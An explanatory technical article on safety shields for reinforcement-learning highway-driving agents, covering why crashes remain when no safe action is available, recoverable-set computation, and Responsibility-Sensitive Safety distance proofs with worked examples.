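# Why a driving safety layer does not guarantee safety: crashes that remain when no safe action is available

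## What a safety layer does and how it runs out of safe actions

A safety layer, which researchers usually call a shield, sits between an automated driving agent and the vehicle. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Engineers add one mostly to agents that have learned to drive by trial and error, because training alone does not show how such an agent will act in unfamiliar traffic. The layer is much simpler than the agent, and its designers can often prove that it never allows an action that breaks a stated rule. But it can only select actions the vehicle can still carry out. When neither braking nor changing lanes would work in time, no safe action is left, and the vehicle crashes even though the layer is working as designed.

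In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many runs it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions to collect as much reward as it can. Much of the research on highway driving uses highway-env, an open-source simulator that the Farama Foundation maintains. According to the foundation's *Highway* page, the car in the default task shares a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. It earns reward for speeds between 20 and 30 m/s and for keeping right, and it loses reward if it collides. The task therefore penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them, so the agent can risk a collision to gain speed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that such penalties don't guarantee safety, because even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes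 the actions it knows to be best can still choose an unsafe one.

At each decision, the agent chooses one of a set of actions. The default set in highway-env has five: change lane left, change lane right, go faster, go slower, and idle, which keeps the current target lane and speed. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* page calls these meta-actions because they change a target lane or speed, and low-level controllers then steer and accelerate towards the target. Some actions are unavailable at times. For example, a car in the leftmost lane cannot move further left, and a car at its top speed cannot go faster. If the agent or the safety layer requests an unavailable action, the simulator treats the request as idle.

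The action names can be misleading. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found that "slower" in this action set only lowers the target speed by 5 m/s. Stopping from 30 m/s takes six "slower" commands. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and accelerating toward a target of 20 m/s, "slower" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car keeps accelerating. A safety proof that takes "slower" to mean "brake" therefore does not hold for the default simulator. For their own experiments, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer switched to another highway-env setting, in which the agent commands acceleration directly.

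### Two ways to put the layer in

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In pre-shielding, the layer identifies the safe actions before the agent decides, and the agent can choose only from those. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, then the layer checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. Each replacement is called an override.

Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, which has more information than the layer about what earns reward. It needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with almost any agent because it needs only the agent's output, but it has drawbacks, mostly in training. Overrides can slow the agent's exploration, and if the agent receives the reward for an action the layer chose, it wrongly attributes that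 reward to the action it proposed. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the vehicle carried out.

Designers of post-shields also have to decide which action to substitute for an unsafe one. Many driving agents are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of every action in the set, and these estimates rank the actions. One comparison method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) goes down this ranking and executes the first action that passes the safety check, while another hands control to a rule-based driver. A simpler design has a fixed rule for each situation. The layer that Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues describe in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* computes the gap the car needs to the vehicle in front and selects "slower" whenever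 the actual gap is no larger. Some of their rule sets also select "faster" when the road ahead is clear enough, so not every override serves safety. Depending on the rules and the agent, the layer changed between about 15 and 63 per cent of the agent's actions.

Prebet and colleagues tested both arrangements on the same single-lane agent, in 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard. One version replaced an unsafe choice with a fallback action, and the other restricted the agent to actions that passed the check. Neither version crashed, and both earned the same average reward. Without a safety layer, the agent crashed in 996 runs. The two versions drove slightly differently, in that only the restricted agent ever idled. All the runs began in states where the proof guaranteed that braking would work, so the comparison does not show what happens when braking would fail.

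When no action passes the check, neither kind of shield can provide a safe action. A pre-shield has no actions to offer, and a post-shield can reject the agent's action but has no safe replacement. Könighofer and colleagues say that formally no shield can exist in this case, and that the practical course is to lower the safety requirement if possible. If the vehicle leaves the safe states while driving, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls for a fallback defined in advance, either a fixed action such as braking or the safest action still available.

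A safety layer that chooses the safest available action does not guarantee that the action is safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses this type of fallback in highway-env, choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. The method can always pick the lowest-risk action from a short list, but that action may still lead to a crash. The accompanying theorem excludes this case by assuming that some fallback action meets the safety limit in every state the car encounters.

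### A car that brakes at once and still crashes

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle appears in its lane 80 m ahead. Another car occupies the next lane, so changing lanes would cause a collision. Without the layer, the agent would keep its speed. The layer overrides it and applies full braking at 8 m/s² until the car stops. By comparison, a single "slower" command in highway-env would reduce the target speed by only 5 m/s.

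The order does not take effect immediately. The response time, the delay between a change on the road and the vehicle's changed action, is 1 s here. A car that makes one decision per second has roughly this delay in the worst case, because an obstacle that appears just after a decision has to wait for the next one. During that second the car covers 30 m at undiminished speed. Braking from 30 m/s to a standstill then takes another 56 m:

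$$30 \times 1 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 86 \text{ m}$$

The car has 80 m. After the response time, 50 m remain for braking, and the speed at the obstacle follows from

$$v^2 = 30^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 50 = 100, \qquad v = 10 \text{ m/s}.$$

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s the car has 100/900, or one ninth, of the energy it had at 30 m/s, so the override has removed eight ninths of the impact energy. For the people in the car, that may be the difference between bruises and death. But a test that only counts crashes scores this crash the same as one at full speed.

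With a response time of 0.5 s, the car covers 15 m before the brakes act, needs 71 m in all, and stops almost 9 m short of the obstacle. The safety layer gives the same order in both cases, but the car stops in time only if the response time is below about 0.8 s. The car could also have avoided the crash with the slower response if it had been travelling about 1.3 m/s slower when the obstacle appeared, so the outcome depended partly on a speed that an earlier check had allowed.

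### Four causes of residual crashes

A residual crash is one that happens even though the safety layer is active. The crash in the example could have happened in several ways, and the remedy depends on which.

Other traffic may have removed every safe action. Suppose the obstacle is a load that has just fallen from a lorry, while a car that had been hanging back draws level in the next lane. Our car could have braked or swerved safely a moment earlier, but now it can do neither. Bombarda and colleagues say their layer cannot guarantee a safe state in operation partly because other vehicles can appear, or change their behaviour, too abruptly for a correction to work. A designer can instead assume worst-case behaviour from all other road users, but Könighofer and colleagues note that this can make a layer overly conservative, and that in some environments no action is safe against everything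 others might do.

The layer may have let the car enter an unrecoverable state at an earlier step, meaning a state from which every available sequence of actions ends in a crash. Suppose the car was travelling at 30 m/s toward an obstacle that had been in plain view for some time. Braking at 110 m would have stopped it with 24 m to spare. A layer that only checks whether the next second is free of collisions would not brake there, because after another second at 30 m/s the car is still undamaged and 80 m from the obstacle. By the next check it is too late to avoid the crash by braking, so the mistake was failing to brake at 110 m. Prebet and colleagues exclude such starting states from their safety theorem because no controller can guarantee safety from them.

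This cause overlaps with the previous one. A falling load can count as bad luck or as something the layer should have left room for, depending on what the designer assumed about other traffic. Anyone who classifies a crash therefore has to state those assumptions first.

A crash can happen because the layer saw or predicted something wrongly. A shield works from a model of the world, and its guarantees are, in the words of Könighofer and colleagues, "always relative to the world model". It can keep the car out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot correct for a camera that fails to recognise a stationary lorry. The model can also get the physics wrong. In the case with the 0.5 s response, the layer calculates a stop at 71 m, which is correct if the brakes deliver 8 m/s². If the road is wet and they deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 105 m and hits the obstacle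 at about 16 m/s. Model errors can cause crashes in simulators too. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small number of crashes in a shielded highway training run and attributes them to a world model that was not fully accurate.

Finally, the override itself may have caused the crash, which makes it an induced crash. Suppose the sensors mistake a shadow for an obstacle, and the layer orders full braking. A second car is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver brakes just as hard but 1 s later. The two cars collide 3 s after the first began to brake, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. There would have been no crash if the layer had let the agent's action through. Lane-change overrides carry a similar risk. The keep-right rule of Bombarda and colleagues treats the right-hand lane as free if the car would observe no vehicle ahead of it there, and the layer receives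 no data on vehicles behind. The layer could in principle send the car into the path of a faster one, although their tests recorded no such crash. In highway-env's default setting, an override to "slower" can also leave the car accelerating, as described above.

A crash is induced if it would not have happened without the override. The crash in the 80 m example would still have happened without it, at three times the speed, so it is residual but not induced. One can check this in a simulator by rerunning the same traffic with the layer switched off, but for a crash on a public road the answer depends on a reconstruction.

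One crash can have several causes. The phantom obstacle combines a perception error with a harmful override. Bombarda and colleagues recorded a crash with combined causes when testing a layer that received data on only the four closest vehicles ahead. In one three-lane run, vehicles in other lanes took up those places, and the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane became visible only as the car overtook one of the others. With one decision per second, the car could not respond in time. The limited view counts as a perception error, and it let the car reach a state that it did not escape at that response time. When the researchers doubled the decision rate and repeated the tests, they saw no further crashes, though the layer's view was as narrow as before. They add that rare failures may still be possible.

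Sorting the evidence from proofs, simulators and public roads by these four causes separates problems that a total crash count combines. For example, a better camera does not help when a load falls 80 m ahead, nor does a longer look-ahead when a driver follows too closely. A crash with more than one cause counts under each, so the counts by cause can add up to more than the number of crashes.

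## Theory: when a safe action is always available

To ensure that a car always has a safe action available, a safety layer must forbid every action that might lead to a state where a crash is unavoidable. This requires identifying those states in advance. Researchers in robotics and in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, have each worked out how to find them.

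### States with no way out

Fraichard and Asama introduced the idea to robotics in *Inevitable collision states*. They define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the system follows afterwards. This is the unrecoverable state of the previous section. Write $C$ for the set of collision states and $s_u(t)$ for the state the vehicle reaches at time $t$ if it starts in $s$ and applies the sequence of controls $u$. Then $s$ is unrecoverable if

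$$\text{for every } u \text{ there is a time } t \ge 0 \text{ with } s_u(t) \in C.$$

Whether a state is recoverable depends on how the vehicle and the obstacles are moving as well as where they are. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall and travelling at 100 km/h. It has not hit anything yet, but neither braking nor turning can prevent a collision. At very low speeds, almost every state short of contact is recoverable, but LaValle writes that the region of inevitable collision "grows dramatically as the speed increases".

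The formula assumes that the obstacles can move in only one way. A driver in the next lane could do many things, so designers of safety layers use a stricter standard. They look for the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the vehicle can avoid a crash forever, whatever the other traffic does within stated assumptions. It is also the largest set of non-crash states that a controller can keep the vehicle inside. Game theorists call it the winning region because they treat driving as a game against the other traffic.

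Under this standard, a state can lie outside the recoverable set even though a crash is not inevitable. For example, a car that follows another too closely will crash if the leader brakes hard, but not if the leader keeps going. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a state dangerous when the environment could force a crash from it, whether or not it does. A layer that gives an absolute guarantee has to avoid all dangerous states, including many that most drivers pass through unharmed every day.

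### Computing the recoverable set

A computer can find the recoverable set by working backwards from the crashes. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture, set out the procedure as a series of deletions:

1. Start with all states that are not crashes.
2. Delete every state in which no action is sure to keep the vehicle among the states that remain.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

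The repetition is necessary because deleting one state can take away the last safe action of another. In symbols, let $f(s,a,e)$ be the next state when the vehicle is in $s$, takes action $a$, and the traffic does $e$. Each pass computes

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some } a \text{ gives } f(s,a,e) \in W_k \text{ for every } e \,\},$$

where $W_0$ contains all non-crash states. If the number of states is finite, the procedure must stop, and whatever remains is the recoverable set. A final pass collects, for each remaining state, all the actions that are sure to lead to another remaining state. These are the actions the layer allows.

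Alechina and Logan illustrate this with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is unsafe. In state 1, either of the agent's actions can lead to state 2, depending on what the environment does. The first pass therefore deletes state 1, although it is itself safe. In state 0 the agent can remain there by choosing "stay", so the recoverable set contains only state 0, with "stay" as its only allowed action.

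In a slightly larger example, a car moves along a lane divided into cells, at a speed $v$ of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Before each move it can change its speed by at most 1. A stationary obstacle is $d$ cells ahead, and the car crashes if it reaches or passes the obstacle's cell. There is no other traffic, so each action has exactly one result and every state outside the recoverable set is unrecoverable.

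The procedure starts with all states where $d$ is at least 1. The first pass deletes the states where the car hits the obstacle on the next move even if it brakes. The second pass deletes one more state, $d=3$ at speed 3. If the car keeps its speed there, it hits the obstacle on the next move, and if it brakes, it reaches $d=1$ at speed 2, which the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing. At $d=4$ and speed 3, for instance, the car can brake to reach $d=2$ at speed 2, which is still in the set.

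| Speed $v$ | Cells covered while braking to a stop | First pass deletes | Second pass deletes | Smallest recoverable $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing | nothing | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | $d=1$ | nothing | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | $d=1$ and $d=2$ | $d=3$ | 4 |

A formula gives the same result. A car that brakes from speed $v$ covers $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stands still, and it must stop short of the obstacle. A state is therefore recoverable exactly when

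$$d > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

If the car is at $d=6$ and speed 3, a layer that checks only the next move would let it keep its speed, because it would end that move three cells short of the obstacle. But from $d=3$ at speed 3, every action leads to a crash. The car hits the obstacle on the next move if it keeps its speed, and if it brakes, it reaches $d=1$ at speed 2 and hits the obstacle one move later even with the hardest braking.

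A layer that uses the recoverable set acts one step earlier. At $d=6$ and speed 3 it allows only braking, which takes the car to $d=4$ at speed 2. From there, keeping speed and braking both lead to recoverable states, so the agent can choose either.

### The guarantee and its conditions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used this method to build safety layers for learning agents. Their driving example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal could be detected. They prove that such a layer always has at least one action to offer, and that the system never breaks the safety rule as long as the environment behaves in a way the model allows.

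From every recoverable state, at least one action leads to another recoverable state whatever the environment does, and the layer allows only such actions. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state will therefore be in a recoverable state after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps. This proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, that the model is correct, and that the state is observed correctly. In the grid example, the failure of any one of these assumptions is enough to cause a crash.

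If the car starts at $d=3$ and speed 3, no safety layer can prevent a crash. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from outside the winning region. Its definitions cover only runs that start inside that region, a condition the paper states once and does not repeat. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) includes the condition in its theorem. The safety check for drones in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) relies on the drone's current state being safe. The paper justifies this by saying that the check runs from launch, so the drone never enters an unsafe state.

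That defence is harder to apply to a car in traffic. If a load falls off a lorry and the model didn't allow for it, the induction must restart from the new state, which may lie outside the recoverable set.

The model also has to describe the car correctly. It fails to do so if the brakes are weaker than modelled, as on the wet road of the previous section, or if it leaves out a delay. If every command takes effect one step late, the car covers another $v$ cells before it begins to slow, and the condition for recovery becomes $d > v(v+1)/2$. At speed 3, the smallest recoverable distance rises from 4 cells to 7. A layer computed without the delay would treat distances of 4, 5 and 6 cells as recoverable, but the real car would crash from all of them.

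The layer that Alshiekh and colleagues describe stops protecting the vehicle once the environment behaves in a way the model rules out. Their construction counts every situation after that as won, because the layer only has to work in environments that conform to the model. The layer therefore allows any action from then on. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. In a car, protection would end the first time traffic did something unforeseen, so a designer would need to specify a fallback for that case.

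Even a small observation error can lead the safety layer to allow an unsafe action. Suppose the car is at $d=6$ and speed 3, but its sensor reports 7 cells. Keeping speed appears to lead to $d=4$, which is recoverable, so the layer allows it. The car actually arrives at $d=3$ and can no longer avoid the crash. A reading of 5 cells would have been harmless here, because the layer would have made the car brake, which is the right action at $d=6$ too.

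Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that could observe only part of a simulated robot's surroundings. The robot detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They withheld the lidar data from one trained agent to make it drive dangerously, and it collided in 78 per cent of runs. The full version of the shield, which still received the data, cut this to about 1 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to what the sensors could not detect and expect that more beams would prevent them. They recorded no collisions in a second simulated environment, where the shield could observe everything.

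### Checking that every state has an allowed action

A safety rule is realizable if the controlled system can always obey it, whatever the environment does. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which only requires that the rule can hold in some possible course of events. For example, the rule "never touch another vehicle" is satisfiable on any road, because all drivers might keep their distance, but it isn't realizable if the model allows other drivers to ram the car.

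On the grid, the rule "do not hit the obstacle on the next move" is satisfiable but not realizable, because every action breaks it at $d=1$ and speed 2. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the definition to models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. In these models, a shield is realizable if an agent that has complied with it so far can always continue to comply, whatever the environment has done or will do. The paper proves that every non-blocking shield, meaning one that always allows at least one action, is realizable.

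A program can check every state of a small grid, but it can't check every real speed and steering angle one by one because these take infinitely many values. Kim and colleagues instead write the safety rules as logical formulas over real numbers and check them before the robot is deployed. The check determines whether the rules permit at least one action for every possible combination of sensor readings and shield memory. If they do, Kim and colleagues call the result a proper shield. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system.

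In general, such a check may never finish for formulas of this kind. Kim and colleagues ensure that it finishes by requiring that any future values a rule refers to follow entirely from the current state and the action. A rule can therefore refer to the future distance to a stationary obstacle but not to another driver's next speed, so a highway rule that depends on that speed needs a different method or a simplifying assumption.

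Their experiments show why testing is a poor substitute for the formal check. Besides the collision rules, they gave the robot a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, to stop it going round in circles. The shield sorts similar actions into groups and forbids a whole group once the robot has used any action in it. With broad groups and a memory of 100 moves, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the narrowest groups and the same memory, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still could.

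A rule can pass the check and still be too weak for a car. The collision rules of Kim and colleagues cover only the next time step. That works for their robot because it chooses its movement afresh at every step and can stand still, while a car carries its speed from one step to the next. For the car on the grid, the designer would have to strengthen the rule so that every move ends with $d > v(v-1)/2$.

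Even the stronger rule would fail the check as Kim and colleagues define it, because they require a permitted action in every state. This includes $d=1$ at speed 3, but a shielded car never reaches that state if it starts inside the recoverable set. They acknowledge that the check may be overly cautious for this reason. A designer can avoid the problem by explicitly assuming in the rule that the car starts inside the set.

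The safety layer also has to find a safe action in time. Kim and colleagues list real-time operation as an open problem for their method, because the solver may take too long to compute a replacement action. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m during each tenth of a second of delay.

### What a layer can do without an allowed action

The set of allowed actions can be empty even when a safe action exists, because some layers test only a sample of the possible actions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller that considers 8 or 16 candidate movements at a time. If none passes the safety check, the controller tries four fallbacks in order: braking to a stop, backing up to the last state that had a permitted action, searching again with more candidates, and calling a human operator.

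The new search can find an action that the smaller sample missed. The other steps suit slow robots better than cars. A car at motorway speed cannot back away from a hazard, and a remote operator cannot take over within a second. The braking step is always available only because Zhong and colleagues assume that engineers have verified in advance that braking works from every state the robot may operate in, and that the robot is still in one of those states.

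If there really is no allowed action, the designer can relax the requirement, and sometimes must do so from the start. Suppose the obstacle on the grid can roll one cell towards the car at every step, and the car cannot reverse. Even a stopped car can then be hit, so the procedure deletes one distance after another until no state is left. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which approximates the recoverable set, states that safety forever cannot be ensured in general when obstacles move, and achieves it only in two special cases.

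A weaker requirement used in robotics is that the vehicle must be at rest if a collision occurs. A stopped car meets this requirement even when something rolls into it and hurts the people inside. Designers can also accept a small probability of a crash, an approach described in a later section. A relaxed rule can still come with a guarantee, but the guarantee covers less.

Another option is to take the least risky action. Tomashevskiy does this in a layer for highway-env and reports that it lowered the average collision rate over four driving tasks from 0.0822 to 0.0069, though some crashes remained. The layer also tightens its limit on risk as traffic gets denser and as the car uses up its allowance of close approaches. Fewer actions then pass the check, so the assumption that at least one always will is less likely to hold.

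In an unrecoverable state, a correct long-range prediction gives every action a crash probability of 1, so the layer needs another measure to rank them, such as impact speed. At $d=3$ and speed 3, the car hits the obstacle at speed 3 if it keeps going and at speed 1 if it brakes on both remaining moves. A one-step prediction would also favour braking, but only because it would wrongly show that braking avoids the crash.

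Many designs use full braking as the fallback, including the train examples in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025). The paper assumes that every state in the proven safe set has a permitted action, so it can guarantee that a permitted fallback exists there. Outside that set, the guarantee does not apply, and full braking may be the wrong choice if swerving would have avoided the crash.

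None of these options restores the original guarantee, because once the car is outside the recoverable set, no action is certain to bring it back inside. The car may still return by luck, for example if it has been following too closely and the leader speeds up, widening the gap. The guarantee applies again once the car is back inside the set.

### The cost of intervening earlier

A layer that keeps the car inside the recoverable set has to intervene sooner and more often than one that uses the one-step check. On the grid at speed 3, the one-step check forbids keeping speed when the obstacle is within 3 cells, while the full computation forbids it within 6. At speed 2 the limit rises only from 2 cells to 3, and at speed 1 the two checks agree. The difference grows with braking distance, so the extra intervention is greatest on fast roads.

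A shield overrides more actions when it has to allow for the worst the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues show this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, the inlet valve has to stay open for three seconds, letting in between 1 and 2 litres per second. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before it closes. Opening it at 94 litres would be safe at the lower rate, but the shield has to forbid this too because the rate is not known in advance.

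Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in crowds, the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. They propose accepting a certain probability of collision instead. On a highway, a car that allowed for every possible move by nearby vehicles might never find a gap to merge into.

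Computing the set exactly can also take too much computation. Computation time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but models of real traffic are huge. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. Designers therefore use approximations. To keep the guarantee, an approximation must leave out any state whose safety is uncertain, which leads to still more overrides. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most earlier approximations were either overly conservative or lacked proper guarantees.

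Designers also disagree about when a layer should step in. Alshiekh and colleagues want it to interfere as little as possible, and they prove that theirs forbids an action only if a violation could follow under the model. But such a layer acts only when the car is about to leave the recoverable set, where often only full braking still works. Jin and colleagues warn that late intervention can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before it reaches its goal. Their layer checks several steps ahead and replans as soon as the agent's intended route would become unsafe. In their grid-world experiments, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best route, though a longer one takes more computation.

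For a car, stepping in early also allows gentler braking. The car from the previous section travels at 30 m/s and responds after 1 s. If the layer orders braking 110 m before a stationary obstacle, the car has 80 m left once it responds and must slow down at about 5.6 m/s². If the layer orders braking at 150 m, 3.75 m/s² is enough, and a driver close behind has a better chance of stopping in time. A layer that steps in more often may therefore cause fewer rear-end crashes than one that brakes later and harder.

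Neither the number of overrides nor the number of crashes is a good measure of a layer's quality on its own. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report both the collision rate and how often the system uses its fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is of little use.

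## Proofs for highway driving and the assumptions they need

The grid example had one stationary obstacle and four speeds. On a highway, speed varies continuously and the vehicle ahead moves too, so a program cannot list every state and delete the bad ones. Researchers instead derive a formula for the room a car needs, or have the car check each plan as it drives. Both approaches yield proofs, all of which depend on assumptions about other drivers, the brakes and the sensors.

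### The safe distance, term by term

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the self-driving technology company Mobileye. The core of RSS is the safe distance, the gap a rear car needs to avoid hitting the car in front if that car suddenly brakes.

The derivation takes the worst case for both cars. The front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for the whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the weakest braking the model permits it. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, four distances matter:

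- The rear car covers $v_r\rho$ during the response time at its original speed.
- Accelerating during that time adds $\frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2$.
- The rear car now travels at $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$ and needs $(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2 / 2a_{\text{min,brake}}$ to stop.
- The front car moves on by $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room.

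The safe distance is the sum of the first three minus the fourth:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which the proof shows is enough. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

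Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its response and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². With a response time of 1 s, the safe distance is

$$30 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 \times 1^2 + \frac{33^2}{2\times 4} - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 111 \text{ m}.$$

Shortening the response time from 1 s to 0.5 s reduces the minimum following distance from 111 m to 83 m. Of the 28 m saved, 15 m is the distance the car would have covered at 30 m/s in the extra half second. About 12 m comes from braking from a lower speed, since the car has less time to accelerate before it brakes, and the rest is the extra distance it would have gained by accelerating.

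Most of the 111 m comes from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², 43 m would be enough. If the model set no limit on the front car's braking, the last term would vanish and the safe distance would be 168 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would treat every car ahead as stationary, which is not workable in normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

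Under the model's driving rule, when the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and a rear car that follows the rule from that moment stops in time to avoid hitting the front car, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the model assumes.

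*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper proved that no collisions occur along the lane. It also translated the model into Python code for simulation, in a way that preserves the safety proof.

### Responsibility and the car that cuts in

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both along the road and across it. The rear car must brake if the distance along the road became unsafe last. If the sideways distance did, a car moving sideways towards the other must stop doing so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every driver follows these rules.

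"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. The rules are a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows them can still crash. The paper gives the example of a car in the middle of a highway with vehicles all around it. The car cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it, and a rule against getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

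Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in just ahead at the same speed. For simplicity, assume that both can brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car holds its speed during a response time of 1 s. The two braking distances cancel and the acceleration term is zero, so the safe distance is $30 \times 1 = 30$ m.

Now suppose the other car leaves only 20 m and brakes fully as soon as it is in the lane. The gap and the delay are the same as in the rear-end crash in the first section. During the 1 s response, the gap shrinks to 16 m and the front car becomes 8 m/s slower than the rear car. Both then brake equally hard, so the speed difference stays the same and the cars collide 2 s later. Braking alone could have prevented the collision only if the response time had been below about 0.67 s.

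A slightly different gap would not change the severity much. At 10 m the cars would collide sooner, but still at a closing speed of 8 m/s, because that speed is the braking rate multiplied by the response time. A faster response lowers the closing speed and shortens the gap the car needs.

The danger is also brief. If the rear car starts braking fully 1 s after the cut-in regardless of what the front car does, they crash only if the front car starts braking fully within a third of a second after the cut-in. But braking fully at every close cut-in would risk another car hitting the rear car from behind, which would be an induced crash.

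Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible for this crash. The cars were already too close along the road before the cut-in, and the sideways distance became unsafe last, so that driver should have stopped moving across. The rear car must still try to evade by braking or steering, if it can do so without causing another accident. If the neighbouring lane is occupied, no such manoeuvre exists here, and the rear car crashes even though it has obeyed every rule.

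The choice of parameters determines both how large the gap must be and who is responsible. With the cautious values used earlier, the safe distance was 111 m, so a driver who cut in 60 m ahead would have broken the rules. With equal braking and no acceleration, the safe distance is 30 m, so the same cut-in is allowed and the rear car is responsible for braking in time.

### A proof for one lane and the check it yields

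Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove a stronger kind of statement for a simpler road. A car under their controller shares one straight lane with one other car, which may be ahead or behind. The theorem says that the two never collide, however long the trip lasts. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Neither car reverses or exceeds a known top speed.
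- Both cars accelerate and brake within known limits.
- The controlled car can always achieve some guaranteed minimum of braking and of acceleration.
- The controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- At the start, the guaranteed braking (or, with the other car behind, the guaranteed acceleration) is enough to avoid a crash.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For a car following another, the condition is that it could still stop without hitting the leader if the leader braked as hard as possible. This condition serves the same purpose as the recoverable set, but it is a formula that covers all speeds at once.

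A tool called ModelPlex then converts the verified controller into an arithmetic condition that software can evaluate for each proposed action. Let $B$ be the guaranteed braking, $B_o$ the leader's hardest braking, $v_e$ and $v_o$ the two speeds, and $a$ the proposed acceleration. If the car will still be moving at the next check, an action that does not brake passes when the gap is larger than

$$\frac{v_e^2}{2B} + \left(1+\frac{a}{B}\right)\left(v_eT+\frac{aT^2}{2}\right) - \frac{v_o^2}{2B_o}.$$

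Multiplying this out gives the RSS safe distance, with $T$ as the response time and the proposed acceleration in place of the maximum. The check is therefore less strict than RSS for an agent that proposes to keep its speed. For an action that brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder, the middle term drops out. With the values of the 111 m example, the required gaps are:

| Proposed action at 30 m/s | Gap needed |
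|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 56 m |
| Keep speed | 86 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 111 m |

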